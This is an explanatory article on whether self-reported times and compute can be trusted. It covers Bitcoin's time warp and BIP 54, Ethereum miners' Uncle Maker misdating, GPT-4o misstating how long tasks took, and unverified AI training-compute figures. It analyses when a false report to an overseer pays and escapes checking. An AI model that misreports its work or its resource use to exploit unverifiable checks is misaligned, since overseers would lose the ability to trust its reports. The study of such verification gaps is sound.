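# Can self-reported time and compute be trusted? False timestamps in blockchains and unverified reports by AI systems and their developers

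## What makes a report of time or compute impossible to check?

A self-reported clock is a measure of time that rests on the word of a party affected by the result. Bitcoin, a digital currency, depends on one because the people who extend its public ledger also write the dates in it, and those dates determine how hard their work will be. AI systems similarly report how long a task took them, and their developers report how much computation a system's training took, how long it ran and when the system went into use. An overseer is anyone or anything that receives such a report and acts on it, such as a user, an evaluator, an auditor, a regulator or a protocol (the set of rules that every participant's software enforces).

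The developer reference *Block Chain* shows an example Bitcoin entry with the time 1415239972, a count of seconds since the start of 1970 that corresponds to 02:12 UTC on 6 November 2014. The reference defines this field as the time when the miner, the person or firm that made the entry, began computing on it, and adds in brackets that this is "according to the miner".

In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) gave OpenAI's language model GPT-4o multi-step programming tasks and asked afterwards how long they had taken. Its answer was "30 seconds" for tasks that had run for ten minutes.

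In December 2026, Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The figure came from Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan also published a curve of training results, a kind of data he noted labs rarely share.

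A stopwatch was enough to show that GPT-4o's answer was false, but no check that simple exists for the miner's date or Anthropic's figure. The reason is easier to see with Bitcoin.

### Blocks, miners and difficulty

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers hold in matching copies, with no bank in charge. The participants must therefore agree on which payment came first, or a payer could spend the same coin twice. In *Bitcoin*, the 2008 paper behind the currency, Nakamoto proposed grouping payments into blocks that each contain a hash of the previous block. A hash is a fixed-length number computed from a piece of data. Any change to the data gives a completely different number, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the number to the data. If someone alters an old block, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next block. Correcting the stored hash changes that block's own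 hash, so every later block would have to be changed too.

To add a block, a miner must supply a proof of work, which is a puzzle solution showing that a certain amount of computation was probably done. The miner computes a single hash of the payments, the previous hash, the date and an arbitrary number. The block is valid if the result is below a threshold called the target. If it isn't, the miner changes the arbitrary number and tries again, because there is no better method than trial and error. *Block arrivals in the Bitcoin blockchain* (Bowden, Keeler and colleagues, 2018) gives an average of about 6.2 × 10²¹ tries per block. The world's miners together made about 10¹⁹ tries a second at the time, so a block took roughly ten minutes. The miner who found it received 12.5 new bitcoins.

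When miners buy more machines, they find blocks sooner, and new coins appear faster than planned. The protocol counters this with a difficulty adjustment, a rule that makes the puzzles harder or easier to keep blocks arriving at a steady rate. Nakamoto's paper describes a moving average, but as the Satoshi Nakamoto Institute's *Bitcoin Paper Errata and Details* points out, the software does something cruder. After every 2,016 blocks it compares the reported time of one block with that of an earlier one. At ten minutes each, 2,016 blocks should take two weeks, or 1,209,600 seconds. With S for the span between the two reported times, in seconds, the rule is

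new difficulty = old difficulty × 1,209,600 ÷ S.

If miners double their machines and finish the 2,016 blocks in one week, S is half of what it should be, the difficulty doubles, and blocks return to one every ten minutes. But S is calculated from the dates miners put on their blocks. If those dates showed two weeks when only one had passed, the difficulty would not change and miners would keep producing coins at twice the intended rate.

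### Why the network takes the miner's word

The rule would ideally follow the miners' total computing capacity, but Law, Erol and Tseng (2023) explain in *Longest-chain Attacks* that nobody can observe that capacity in a network anyone may join, so the protocol has to infer it. In their simplified model, the time needed to find a block equals its difficulty divided by the capacity at work on it, so anyone who knows the difficulty and the time can calculate the capacity. The difficulty is public but the time is not, so the protocol instead uses the timestamp, which is the date and time that the miner attaches to the block.

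The proof of work is the one thing in a block that a miner can't fake, but it doesn't show when the miner did the work or how long it took. A large mining firm computes a given number of hashes in far less time than a small one, and the finished solution looks the same from either. A miner can also find a block, withhold it and publish it later, as Law and colleagues note.

Nakamoto started from an older technique in which people publish the hash of a document in a newspaper. The document must have existed before the paper went to press, and every reader can confirm the date on the front page. Bitcoin replaces the newspaper with proof of work. The chain of hashes still fixes the order of events, which is all the ledger needs to stop double spending, but it doesn't give readers a date they can confirm. Neiman (2018), in *How accurate are the Bitcoin timestamps?*, a message to the Bitcoin developers'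 mailing list, concluded that the protocol includes timestamps only to adjust the difficulty.

Participants compare the date on a new block with their own clocks and refuse the block if its date is too far in the future. Another rule sets a loose limit on dates in the past. Neiman argues that a tight limit on old dates would fail because the receiving computer can't distinguish between a new block with a false date, an honest old block with many others on their way behind it, and a block that took a long time to mine. The network also has no master clock to check dates against. It has thousands of separate clocks, and no participant can read another's directly.

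A computer that was connected when a block arrived has some evidence of when the block was made. The block contains the hash of its predecessor, so it must have been made after the predecessor existed and before the computer received it. A computer that joins the network years later and downloads the whole chain has no record of when the blocks arrived. According to *(Short Paper) Towards More Reliable Bitcoin Timestamps* (2018), such newcomers have hardly any guarantee of when past blocks were made.

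### Tokens, seconds and operations

Time depends on effort and speed in AI, as it does in mining, so an overseer who knows only one of the three cannot work out the others. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are pieces of text, often parts of words. Wall-clock time is the time that passes on an outside clock, which Garikaparthi measured from when the request was sent until the response was complete. The same number of tokens can take different amounts of time. In Garikaparthi's example, 200 tokens of program code take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 seconds through a provider's network connection and 20 seconds on a consumer's graphics card. The model has no access to its own speed while it writes, so it could not calculate the time even from an exact count of its tokens.

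Training is the much larger computation that produces the model. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, roughly one addition or multiplication. Governments have begun to base requirements on this number. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites the European Union's AI Act, which puts extra requirements on general-purpose systems whose training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

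Two people could carefully add up the compute used to develop the same model and get different totals, because the total depends on what they include. When legislators drafted the EU law, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, made up 90 to 99 per cent of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Developers now also use a lot of compute to generate artificial training data and for later rounds of training in reasoning, which existing rules often leave out.

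An outsider who wants to estimate a developer's compute has to guess at the chips used, their speed, how long they ran and their utilisation, the share of peak speed that a computation achieves. Such guesses can be loose, as the reaction to Anthropic's statement shows. In a LessWrong discussion of a post in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov recalled estimating one family of Claude models at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. After reading the company's figure, Nesov changed several assumptions at once, including the number format, the utilisation and the amount of training text relative to model size, and arrived at about half as many chips. Nesov also pointed out that Anthropic's figure covers only "most" models, so the largest ones may have used more. The revision is sensible, but it can't serve as a check on Anthropic because Nesov fitted the new assumptions to Anthropic's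 number.

### Error, tampering and false statement

A wrong report can be an honest error, in which the reporter passes on wrong information without meaning to deceive. *Interpreting nTime for the purpose of Bitcoin-attested timestamps* (Todd, 2016) lists ways in which honest miners could all misdate their blocks together. A botched change to daylight-saving time could put their clocks an hour out, or many of them could rely on the same broken time server. As far as the experiment shows, GPT-4o's "30 seconds" was also an honest error, because the model had no clock to read and no incentive to report a short time.

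Tampering differs because someone alters the instrument, so even a sincere reporter passes on a false reading. Law and colleagues mention an attack of this kind, which Boverman described, on the counter that Bitcoin participants used to track network time. The victims' software then checks blocks against a clock that the attacker has shifted.

A report is a false statement when the instrument works and the reporter knows its reading but gives a different one. For example, Todd's dishonest miner knows the time but writes the earliest date the rules allow.

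A more accurate clock fixes honest error, and a well-guarded clock prevents tampering, but neither stops a reporter from reading the clock correctly and writing down a different time. To detect this kind of false report, the overseer needs evidence from another source.

It is often hard to tell which of the three has happened. Of the 500,000 Bitcoin blocks up to November 2017, Bowden and colleagues found 13,618 dated earlier than the block before, about 1,000 of them by more than ten minutes. At least one date in each pair is wrong, but often it is the earlier block's, because one miner wrote a date in the future and the next wrote the correct one. Bowden and colleagues suspected that some miners misdate on purpose, since a miner can see the previous date before starting. But they also offered a harmless explanation for this, that some mining software varies the timestamp to get fresh inputs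 for the hash. Those dates are deliberately inaccurate but not meant to influence anyone. A single odd date is therefore poor evidence of strategic reporting, which means choosing what to report for its effect on the overseer's decision instead of its accuracy.

### What an overseer can check, and when

An overseer can check some reports immediately. Confirming a miner's proof of work takes one hash, while producing it takes about 10²¹. A user who times a model can check its report of how long it worked just as easily, but someone who later receives only the finished text cannot.

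Other reports can be checked later if someone kept records and lets the overseer see them. A company's compute figures could in principle be checked this way, but until outsiders can verify them, the public has only the company's word. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give outside evaluators access to internal systems and data so that they can monitor such figures. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their compute and that an independent auditor verify these disclosures.

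Some reports cannot be checked because the evidence never existed or is gone. Bowden and colleagues point out that a computer connected to the network can log when blocks arrive, but nobody can reconstruct arrival times for a period when no computer was logging them. A report is therefore unverifiable if the overseer cannot check it against independent evidence with an acceptable amount of effort and money, and the amount needed depends on who is checking and when.

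A margin for error can sometimes substitute for a check. Todd wanted to use Bitcoin's ledger to show that a document existed before a certain time. He suggested taking the latest date among the block that records the document and several that follow it, then adding two hours for honest clock error. If half of all mining power were dishonest, seven blocks would give a 99 per cent chance that an honest miner had dated at least one. Tom Harding objected on the mailing list that dishonest miners could build a run of blocks themselves, and Todd accepted that the figure holds only if those miners are unwilling to lose money by trying.

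In a model by Law and colleagues, a chain's security also depends heavily on whether timestamps can be verified. An attacker secretly builds a rival chain to replace the honest one, starting two blocks behind. If the attacker must date blocks truthfully, each block mined quickly raises the difficulty of the attacker's next one, and catching up takes about 7.5 times the honest miners' combined power, however long the attack lasts. If the attacker can choose the dates, the difficulty adjustment gives much weaker protection, especially on chains that adjust often.

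### When a false report pays

A party has both a reason to misreport and a fair prospect of getting away with it when three conditions hold:

1. A rule acts on the report, so that a different answer leads to a different outcome.
2. The reporter gains from one answer over another.
3. Checking the report is costly or impossible for the overseer.

A miner's claim to have done the work meets the first two conditions, because a reward depends on it, but not the third, because computing one hash is enough to detect a false claim. The timestamp in the same block meets all three. Bitcoin Optech's *Time warp* explains that the difficulty adjustment depends on miners including the approximate current time, and Todd observes that all miners have an incentive for timestamps to move forward, which keeps the difficulty down.

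GPT-4o's answer met none of the three conditions, because no rule used it, there was no reward for reporting a short time, and Garikaparthi had measured the actual time. The EU does have a rule that uses reported training compute, and a company that reports just under 10²⁵ FLOP would have fewer duties than one that reports just over. Anthropic's "fewer than 10²⁶" could be above or below that threshold. Whether the third condition holds for a company depends on who outside it can see the training records.

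## How can false timestamps lower Bitcoin's mining difficulty?

Bitcoin adjusts its mining difficulty every 2,016 blocks (about two weeks), using only the timestamps on the first and last blocks of that period. Miners who control both timestamps can make the period look longer than it was, which lowers the difficulty even though their machines haven't slowed down. Developers call the main way of doing this the time warp attack. Nobody has carried it out on Bitcoin, but attackers have used it on smaller currencies, and code for a rule change that would prevent it was still under review in November 2026.

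### Which dates the network accepts

*Bitcoin Timestamp Security* describes two tests that each computer on the network applies to a new block's date. The date must be less than two hours ahead of the computer's own estimate of the time, and it must be later than the median date of the previous 11 blocks. If those 11 dates are accurate, their median is about an hour old, so a miner can date a new block roughly an hour in the past.

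The rules let a block have an earlier timestamp than the block before it. Otherwise, a miner who followed a block timestamped nearly two hours ahead would have to use a time nearly two hours ahead as well.

A single extreme timestamp hardly moves the median of the last 11 blocks' timestamps, though it would shift their average. To hold the median back, a miner must have produced at least six of those 11 blocks. *Bitcoin Timestamp Security* estimates that a miner with 1 per cent of the network's computing power has about a one in 2 billion chance of doing this in any given run of 11, which means a wait of some 43,000 years. A miner with half the power could expect six blocks in a row about every 12 hours, but would hold the median back by only a few hours, for a block or so. Holding it back permanently takes about 55 per cent of the network's power.

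The two-hour limit depends on the clock of whoever receives the block, so a block that the network refuses today can become acceptable later, when its timestamp is no longer too far ahead. The median test uses only timestamps in the chain, so anyone can repeat it years later, but miners wrote all of those timestamps.

### The gap between periods

A period of 2,016 blocks has only 2,015 intervals between its first and last blocks. No period includes the interval between the last block of one period and the first block of the next. If miners are honest, this mistake is trivial, since it makes each period about ten minutes too long.

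The gap between periods matters because dates can jump backwards across it without affecting the difficulty. One period can end at the true time and the next can start at a date weeks earlier, so the same weeks count twice. If each period started from the date on which the previous one ended, a false date that lengthened one period would shorten the adjacent one by the same amount, and the miners would gain nothing overall.

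In an example from Bitcoin Optech, which publishes a technical newsletter, attackers give almost every block the earliest timestamp the median test allows, so the chain's timestamps advance by seconds while weeks go by. They give the true time only to the last block of each period.

In the first period this achieves nothing, because the first and last blocks both have roughly accurate dates. But the median timestamp is still close to where it started, so the first block of the second period can be dated two weeks in the past. When the second period ends, another two weeks later, it appears to have taken four weeks, so the difficulty halves.

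The miners now need only one week for the third period. They again date its first block close to the start of the attack, five weeks before the period ends. By the timestamps, the 2,016 blocks took five weeks, or about 25 minutes each, so the difficulty falls again.

| Period | Real duration | Apparent duration | Difficulty afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | unchanged |
| Second | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | one half of the original |
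| Third | 1 week | 5 weeks | one fifth of the original |

With honest dates, the difficulty would have doubled after the third period because blocks came at twice the intended rate. With the false dates it falls instead, and each cut makes the next period shorter. The process ends at about six blocks a second, because timestamps are in whole seconds and six blocks can share one second before the median increases.

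### Who could do it, and what it would damage

The attack needs most of the network's mining power because honest blocks would otherwise pull the median timestamp back to the present. According to Bitcoin Optech, a group slightly short of a majority might manage it through selfish mining, in which miners withhold blocks to gain influence over the others. A smaller miner could still misdate blocks whenever the chance arose. *Great Consensus Cleanup Revival* (Poinsot, 2024) considered this strategy and found the gain "ridiculously small" for any minority, so a single miner has almost no reason to try it.

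A majority of miners would have a reason to attack, but others could see them doing it, because anyone can read the timestamps in the chain and the attack takes weeks to build up. Poinsot and Matt Corallo proposed a remedy in *Consensus Cleanup* (2024), also known as Bitcoin Improvement Proposal 54 (BIP 54). They write that attackers could bring the difficulty to its minimum within 38 days.

After that, Bitcoin Optech estimates, they could claim all the bitcoins not yet issued in about another month. In April 2024 those coins were worth about $91 billion. Some contracts lock funds until the median date in the chain passes a set date, and their owners would have to wait much longer than they expected. Blocks would arrive too quickly for many computers to process, and miners might no longer agree on a single chain. As Poinsot points out, a majority of miners can normally only block payments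 for a while, but with the time warp it could ruin the network.

Miners who ruined Bitcoin would also destroy the value of their own coins and machines, which is probably why none have tried. Poinsot accepts this and worries more about a milder version. In Bitcoin Magazine's *The Core Issue*, he describes miners agreeing to produce a block every 2.5 minutes instead of every ten. The network could then fit four times as many payments, so fees would probably fall and users might welcome the change. It would hurt the people who run the network's computers, and future miners, because current miners would have taken their coins early. Some developers have proposed using the flaw on purpose. A 2018 design called forward blocks would have used a time warp to fit in more payments.

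Developers have disagreed about how urgent the problem is. Those who would leave it alone argue that everyone would see the attack coming, that it takes weeks, and that a majority of miners is dangerous anyway. Poinsot replies that a month is very little time for users to agree on new rules and install them, and that they might not agree at all if fees were falling. Bitcoin's record so far favours those who would leave the problem alone. But the number of new coins per block halves at intervals, and Poinsot thinks miners with shrinking incomes may become more willing to form a cartel. The mild version of the attack also weakens the argument that people would see it coming, since exposing a false date achieves little if the people who could object benefit from it.

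### Attacks on smaller currencies and test networks

*Bitcoin Timestamp Security* lists several time warp attacks on other currencies. The first was in 2011 against Geist Geld, an experimental coin with very short intervals between blocks. Whitecoin appears to have suffered one in 2014, and attackers hit Verge twice in 2018, six weeks apart. It is much easier to gain a majority of the mining power on a small currency, because most of the machines that could mine it are mining something else, and an attacker only has to redirect some of them.

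Bitcoin's test networks, where developers try out software using coins of no value, have had similar trouble. Because of a quirk in its difficulty rule, testnet3 produced 1,482,878 blocks in eight years, about 3.5 times the intended number. Its successor, testnet4, included a fix for the time warp but kept an exception that makes a block very easy to mine if 20 minutes appear to have passed since the last one. Miners abused the exception by putting future timestamps on blocks, until the median timestamp in the chain was later than the actual time.

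Nobody could sell the coins, so this is weak evidence of what miners would do for money. But it exposed faults in mining software that changed the design of BIP 54.

### The boundary rule in BIP 54

The obvious repair, making the periods overlap, would require a hard fork. Existing software would reject blocks made under the new rule, so every user would have to upgrade. BIP 54 is a soft fork, which only forbids some blocks that existing software would accept.

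Under its first timestamp rule, the first block of a period may not be dated more than two hours before the last block of the previous period. Attackers who want to date the start of a period early must therefore date the end of the previous one early too. Bitcoin Optech explains that this raises the difficulty by as much as they can lower it afterwards.

Corallo's original 2019 proposal allowed ten minutes instead of two hours. Ten minutes happens to compensate almost exactly for the missing interval. When the developer Pieter Wuille simulated an attack under that limit, blocks arrived every 599.9997 seconds on average, very close to the intended 600.

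Sjors Provoost, another developer, objected to the ten-minute allowance. In *Timewarp attack 600 second grace period* (2024), he reported that two programs used by groups of miners had produced invalid blocks on testnet4 because they ignored the time that Bitcoin's software supplied and used the computer's clock. On the main network, a hostile miner could date the last block of a period slightly more than ten minutes ahead. A competitor with faulty software would then write the correct time on the next block, and lose the reward when the network rejected that block because its date was too early. A longer allowance prevents this because the network already refuses dates more than two hours ahead.

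Poinsot at first defended a ten-minute allowance. He calculated that attackers could cut the difficulty by 10 per cent in about 18 periods with a two-hour allowance, but would need 212 periods with ten minutes. He had wrongly assumed that the gains build up from one period to the next, and he later withdrew the figures. When the difficulty drops by 0.6 per cent, the next 2,016 blocks arrive 0.6 per cent faster, and the attackers have to use the next false date to cancel that out, so they can't add to the first small reduction. In Wuille's simulation, the two-hour allowance reduced the average interval to 596.7 seconds. Poinsot and Corallo put the effect of the longer allowance at about 2.2 seconds a block, which is also well below 1 per cent.

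BIP 54 thus leaves attackers a little room to falsify timestamps so that honest miners with bad software don't lose their blocks. Dishonest reporters can exploit any allowance for honest error, so an allowance should be judged by how much they can gain from it. Under BIP 54, that gain is small and doesn't grow.

### The Murch–Zawy flaw

The second timestamp rule deals with a flaw found during review of the first. In August 2024 the developer Zawy noticed that miners could use false timestamps to lower the difficulty without using the gap. Murch (2024) worked out the details in *Zawy's Alternating Timestamp Attack* and found a stronger variant. Bitcoin Optech (2024) called the attack particularly consequential for testnet4, which already had the boundary rule.

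The flaw depends on Bitcoin's rule that the difficulty never changes by more than a factor of four at once. Under this rule, any period that appears shorter than half a week counts as half a week, even if its last block is dated before its first and its length is negative. Attackers could date the end of some periods weeks into the future, which lowers the difficulty, and then return to an early date through a period of negative length. That return should raise the difficulty hugely, but the rule limits the increase to a factor of four.

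Other computers would refuse blocks dated weeks in the future, so the attackers would have to mine in secret for about 16 weeks until real time caught up. Murch estimated that a miner with slightly more than half the network's power would mine about 39,800 blocks this way. Zawy pointed out that the same miner, mining in secret with ordinary dates, would get 14,112 blocks in that time, because the difficulty of the secret chain would adjust to the miner's own power. The false dates would therefore produce about 2.8 times as many blocks.

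Poinsot considers this less worrying than the time warp because the need for secrecy rules out the mild version, in which miners and users openly benefit together. The remedy is also simple, as BIP 54 forbids the last block of a period from being dated earlier than the first.

Wuille asked whether attackers could still exploit the cap with a period of almost no length, and found no way to do it. But he found that if the cap were two instead of four, miners could fit three periods' worth of blocks into 2.83 periods of apparent time and finish at the difficulty they started with. Similar tricks work for any cap below e (about 2.72), so Bitcoin's cap of four is high enough to prevent them.

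### Where the proposal stands

BIP 54 is not in force on the main network. Poinsot, under the username darosior, changed its status to "Complete" on 22 May 2026 in a change request (darosior, 2026, *BIP 54*), so the online copies still labelled "Draft" are out of date. "Complete" means that its authors have finished their planned work and recommend adoption. The text still sets no date or procedure for activation, and the developer Anthony Towns was surprised that a rule change could reach this status without them.

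In February, Poinsot (2026) announced in *BIP 54 active on Bitcoin Inquisition* that the rules were already running on Bitcoin Inquisition, a testbed for such changes. Bitcoin Optech's *Consensus cleanup soft fork* also lists a draft for a new public test network that would apply them from its first block. In July, darosior (2026) submitted the code for Bitcoin Core, the software that most of the network's rules come from, in *Implement BIP 54 (Consensus Cleanup) without mainnet activation*. Reviewers were still working on it in mid-November. The code turns the rules on only for a local test network, and the submission leaves activation on the main network, "if any", for a separate decision.

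By July 2026, 42.2 per cent of miners were filling in one field of their blocks in a way compatible with BIP 54, according to Bitcoin Park's *TUESDAY, JUL28*. Mike Schmidt of Bitcoin Optech, who clarified the figure, stressed that this is not formal support for activation. The field belongs to another of the proposal's four fixes and has nothing to do with timestamps.

Bitcoin stores timestamps as 32-bit numbers, which run out in 2106. Bitcoin Optech (2026) reported that Josh Doman asked whether to relax BIP 54's timestamp restriction so that a later soft fork could deal with this.

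### How far a false date can stray

BIP 54 constrains only the timestamps of the first and last blocks in each period, because only those affect the difficulty. People who use the chain as a historical record need to know how wrong any block's timestamp could be. Tzinas, Sridhar and Zindros (2023) proved a limit on this error, under certain assumptions, in *On-Chain Timestamps Are Accurate*.

In the model, each block must have a later date than every block before it, so a dishonest miner can't choose an arbitrarily old date. Honest miners date their blocks truthfully. If the chain always contains a recent honest block, a false date can't be far behind the true time.

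To turn this into a number, suppose that every run of ℓ blocks contains at least one honest block, that participants disregard the newest k blocks as unsettled, and that the chain grows by at least τ blocks per unit of time. Then the newest honest block that counts is at most about (k + ℓ) ÷ τ old, and no newly settled entry can have a date further in the past than that. The exact bound is

v = max(s, (k + ℓ) ÷ τ) + 1,

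where s is the shortest stretch of time over which the growth rate holds. With invented figures of ℓ = 50, k = 6 and one block every ten minutes, 56 blocks take 560 minutes. A false date could then be a little over nine hours old, provided s is no longer than that.

The proof assumes an honest majority, a shared clock, a network that delivers messages within a known delay, and a fixed difficulty. The time warp attack violates the assumptions of an honest majority and a fixed difficulty. It also needs timestamps that go backwards, which the model forbids but Bitcoin permits. The result is good evidence that a dishonest minority can't distort the record by much, but it doesn't show that Bitcoin is safe from the time warp attack.

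Tzinas and colleagues also show that the limit on network delay is essential. If messages can take arbitrarily long, a participant may be cut off while the others record a payment with an accurate date. When that participant reconnects, the payment is new to them but its date is old, so no fixed bound can hold.

Even where a bound holds, it leaves a range of possible times. If a Bitcoin block is dated 14:00, a miner may have found it soon after noon and dated it ahead, or found it at about 14:55 and dated it back to just above the median. In either case the date passes every test the network applies, so only a record from outside the chain, such as a receipt from a trusted timestamping service, could show that it is false.

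## How were Ethereum miners found to be misdating blocks?

For two years, one of the largest groups of miners on Ethereum dated some of its blocks one second too early, and nobody noticed. Ethereum is the best-known cryptocurrency after Bitcoin, and until September 2022 it also relied on proof of work. In August 2022, Yaish, Stern and Zohar (2022) reported that miners had used false timestamps to push competitors' blocks out of the chain. They call this the first confirmed manipulation of a major cryptocurrency's consensus rules, the rules by which participants agree on a single chain. Earlier time warp attacks had hit only small currencies.

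The miners' false dates made their own blocks slightly harder, and under Ethereum's rules, harder blocks took priority over easier ones. This is almost the reverse of a time warp, which makes everyone's puzzles easier.

### A new difficulty for every block

Ethereum's blocks arrived about every 13 seconds, and each had its own difficulty. The calculation used the gap between the block's timestamp and that of its parent, the block before it. With n for the number of complete 9-second steps in that gap, the rule was

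difficulty = parent's difficulty × (1 + (1 − n) ÷ 2,048).

| Reported gap | n | Difficulty compared with the parent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 seconds | 0 | higher by one part in 2,048 |
| 9 to 17 seconds | 1 | unchanged |
| 18 to 26 seconds | 2 | lower by one part in 2,048 |
| 27 to 35 seconds | 3 | lower by two parts in 2,048 |

The full rule had other terms, but they were the same for any two blocks with the same parent. The 13-second average follows from the 9-second steps. If blocks arrive at random with that average, about half of the gaps are shorter than nine seconds and raise the difficulty, and the longest gaps lower it enough to offset those increases.

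Every block's timestamp affected the difficulty on Ethereum, whereas only two in every 2,016 do on Bitcoin. Any Ethereum miner who found a block could therefore slightly influence the difficulty, regardless of their share of the network's computing power.

### Why a slightly harder block won

A new block takes time to reach the whole network, and Ethereum's blocks came so close together that two miners often found rival blocks with the same parent. The other participants chose the branch with more total difficulty. Ethereum called the losing block an uncle. A later block could list the uncle, in which case the uncle's miner received part of the usual reward but none of the fees from the payments in it.

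Suppose the parent's difficulty is 2,048,000 and two miners each find a block ten seconds after it. One records the true time. Ten seconds contain one complete step, so n is 1 and the difficulty stays at 2,048,000. The other records a time eight seconds after the parent, which makes n zero and raises the difficulty to 2,049,000. The two branches are identical up to the parent, so the misdated block's branch has 1,000 more total difficulty and everyone adopts it. If both had recorded the true time, the branches would have tied, and geth, the most popular Ethereum software, would have picked between them at random.

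A miner who misdates a block has to choose the false date before finding a solution, and the harder puzzle takes about 0.05 per cent more tries on average. In return, the miner is certain to win a tie that it would otherwise have an even chance of winning.

Other participants had no grounds to reject such a block, because Ethereum required a block's date to be later than its parent's and not too far ahead of the receiving computer's clock. A date eight seconds after the parent's meets both requirements.

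### Three theorems about the attack

Yaish and colleagues named the attack Uncle Maker because it turns competitors' blocks into uncles. They described several variants and proved their main results about one, the Riskless Uncle Maker.

In this variant, the attacker acts after a competitor has published a block dated at least 9 but less than 18 seconds after its parent. An honest miner would start work on the next block, but the attacker spends nine seconds trying to mine a rival block with the same parent and a false timestamp less than nine seconds after the parent's. If the attempt succeeds, the rival has the higher difficulty and replaces a block that the network had already accepted.

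According to Yaish and colleagues' summary of the first theorem, the attacker is exactly as likely to succeed as to mine a block honestly. The competitor's block has the same difficulty as its parent. An honest successor found within nine seconds would be harder to mine by one part in 2,048, and so is the attacker's rival block, so the attacker loses nothing by trying to mine the rival. After nine seconds the honest successor becomes easier to mine, and continuing the attack means accepting a lower chance of mining a block. If another miner extends the competitor's block in the meantime, the attacker moves on. Each try has the same chance of success however many have failed before it, so the attacker loses no more than an honest miner who was also beaten to the next block.

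Under the second theorem, the attacker has the same expected number of blocks as an honest miner but a larger share of the chain. For example, a miner might produce 25 out of 100 blocks by mining honestly. If five of those 25 replace other miners' blocks instead of following them, the chain has only 95 blocks, and the miner's share rises from 25 to 26.3 per cent.

The third theorem is that the attacker's expected reward also rises, in absolute terms and relative to the other miners' rewards. One reason is that the attacker gets transaction fees that would have gone to the miner of the replaced block, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great, a website that catalogues cryptocurrency failures.

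These results set Uncle Maker apart from selfish mining, in which a miner may lose the blocks it withholds if other miners get ahead. Researchers had shown that selfish mining could be profitable, but according to *Uncle Maker* (2023), the peer-reviewed version of the work, nobody had observed it in practice. The difference in risk may partly explain this, since a pool that tries selfish mining can lose money while it learns how to do it.

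In the forum post *Staircase Unrestricted Uncle Maker Attack*, Nakamoto-JJ has since objected to the word "riskless", pointing out that a successful attack can raise the difficulty of later blocks, so that every miner, including the attacker, finds fewer of them per hour. By the post's own measure, this risk is small for the original attack, at 0.07. The objection doesn't contradict the first theorem, which concerns only the chance of finding the next block. But the attack isn't entirely riskless for an attacker who cares about income over months.

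### What a quarter of the mining power could earn

Nakamoto-JJ's post also gives the clearest figures for the size of the gain. It lists an "extra profit share of 26.12%" from the Riskless Uncle Maker for a miner with 25 per cent of the mining power. Despite the word "extra", 26.12 per cent is the miner's share of all rewards. An honest miner of that size would expect 25 per cent, so the attack raises the miner's share by 1.12 percentage points, or about 4.5 per cent.

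The post presents two more elaborate variants, which would give a miner of the same size 28.41 and 33.30 per cent of the rewards, about 14 and 33 per cent more than its fair share. These figures come from mathematical analysis, and simulations of a chain with Ethereum's type of difficulty rule agreed with them. They are what a miner could gain under the rule, which may be more than any miner has gained.

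A gain of 4.5 per cent is modest, but miners can also profit outside the chain. Yaish and Zohar had already studied this with a colleague in *Blockchain Stretching & Squeezing* (2022), which examines how miners could change the time between blocks by manipulating the difficulty adjustment. A miner with 25 per cent of the mining power could lengthen the interval by up to 54 per cent on Ethereum and 33 per cent on Bitcoin, or shorten it by up to 9 per cent on Ethereum.

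The profit comes from lending services that measure time differently. Some, such as Compound, charge interest for each block, while others, such as Aave, pay it according to elapsed time. Suppose a miner borrows from Compound at a rate meant to equal 5 per cent a year and deposits the money with Aave at 5 per cent. If blocks take 54 per cent longer, the loan costs only about 3.2 per cent a year, while the deposit still pays 5. *Blockchain Stretching & Squeezing* estimates that such gaps could let a miner with 25 per cent of Ethereum's mining power increase mining profits by up to 35 per cent, after subtracting lost block rewards.

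This 35 per cent is a model's upper limit on the gain in profit, so it isn't comparable with the 33.30 per cent share of rewards. Bitcoin appeared more resistant, partly because its difficulty rule is harder to influence and partly because its miners have more to lose in block rewards. Still, the lending example shows that a protocol's designers can't work out a reporter's incentives from the protocol's own rewards alone. Compound measured time by counting blocks, which gave miners a reason, unrelated to winning blocks, to distort the count.

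### The missing multiples of nine

The miners that Yaish and colleagues identified belonged to F2Pool, then the second-largest mining pool on Ethereum. A pool combines the computing power of many miners and divides the rewards among them. Its operator decides what each block contains, including its timestamp.

In a post reproduced by the news site CryptoSlate, Yaish explained that F2Pool set a block's timestamp one second early whenever the gap from its parent reached a point at which the difficulty should have dropped. A block found nine seconds after its parent was recorded as eight seconds after it, and one found after 18 seconds was recorded as 17. Each block thus kept the higher difficulty of the shorter gap, which gave it an advantage over any honest rival found in the same second.

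None of these dates was suspicious on its own, because an eight-second gap was common on Ethereum and two honest miners' clocks could easily differ by a second. But F2Pool had changed every gap of 9, 18 or 27 seconds, so none of its blocks had a gap divisible by nine.

An honest pool would be very unlikely to do that by chance. In a rough model where blocks arrive at random, 13 seconds apart on average, about 8 per cent of the gaps are multiples of nine seconds. The chance that one honest block avoids them is 92 per cent. The chance that 100 in a row do is about one in 4,000, and for 1,000 blocks it is about one in 10³⁶. F2Pool avoided multiples of nine for two years, and a pool with a tenth of Ethereum's mining power would have produced 100 blocks in under four hours.

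Honest error doesn't explain the pattern either. If F2Pool's clock had been a second slow, nine-second gaps would have been recorded as eight, but ten-second gaps would have been recorded as nine, so multiples of nine would still have appeared. To remove only those gaps, the pool's software had to have the correct time and change it exactly at the steps in the difficulty rule. The dates were therefore false statements rather than errors or the result of tampering with a clock. This pattern is much stronger evidence of deliberate misdating than Bowden and colleagues had for Bitcoin.

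The pattern is evidence that F2Pool misdated blocks, but it doesn't identify which ones. Some of the gaps the pool reported as eight seconds really were eight seconds, and others were nine. By the same rough calculation, slightly under half of these eight-second gaps were false, so anyone judging a single block could do little better than guess. An overseer would have had good evidence for punishing the pool's general conduct but almost none for correcting a particular date.

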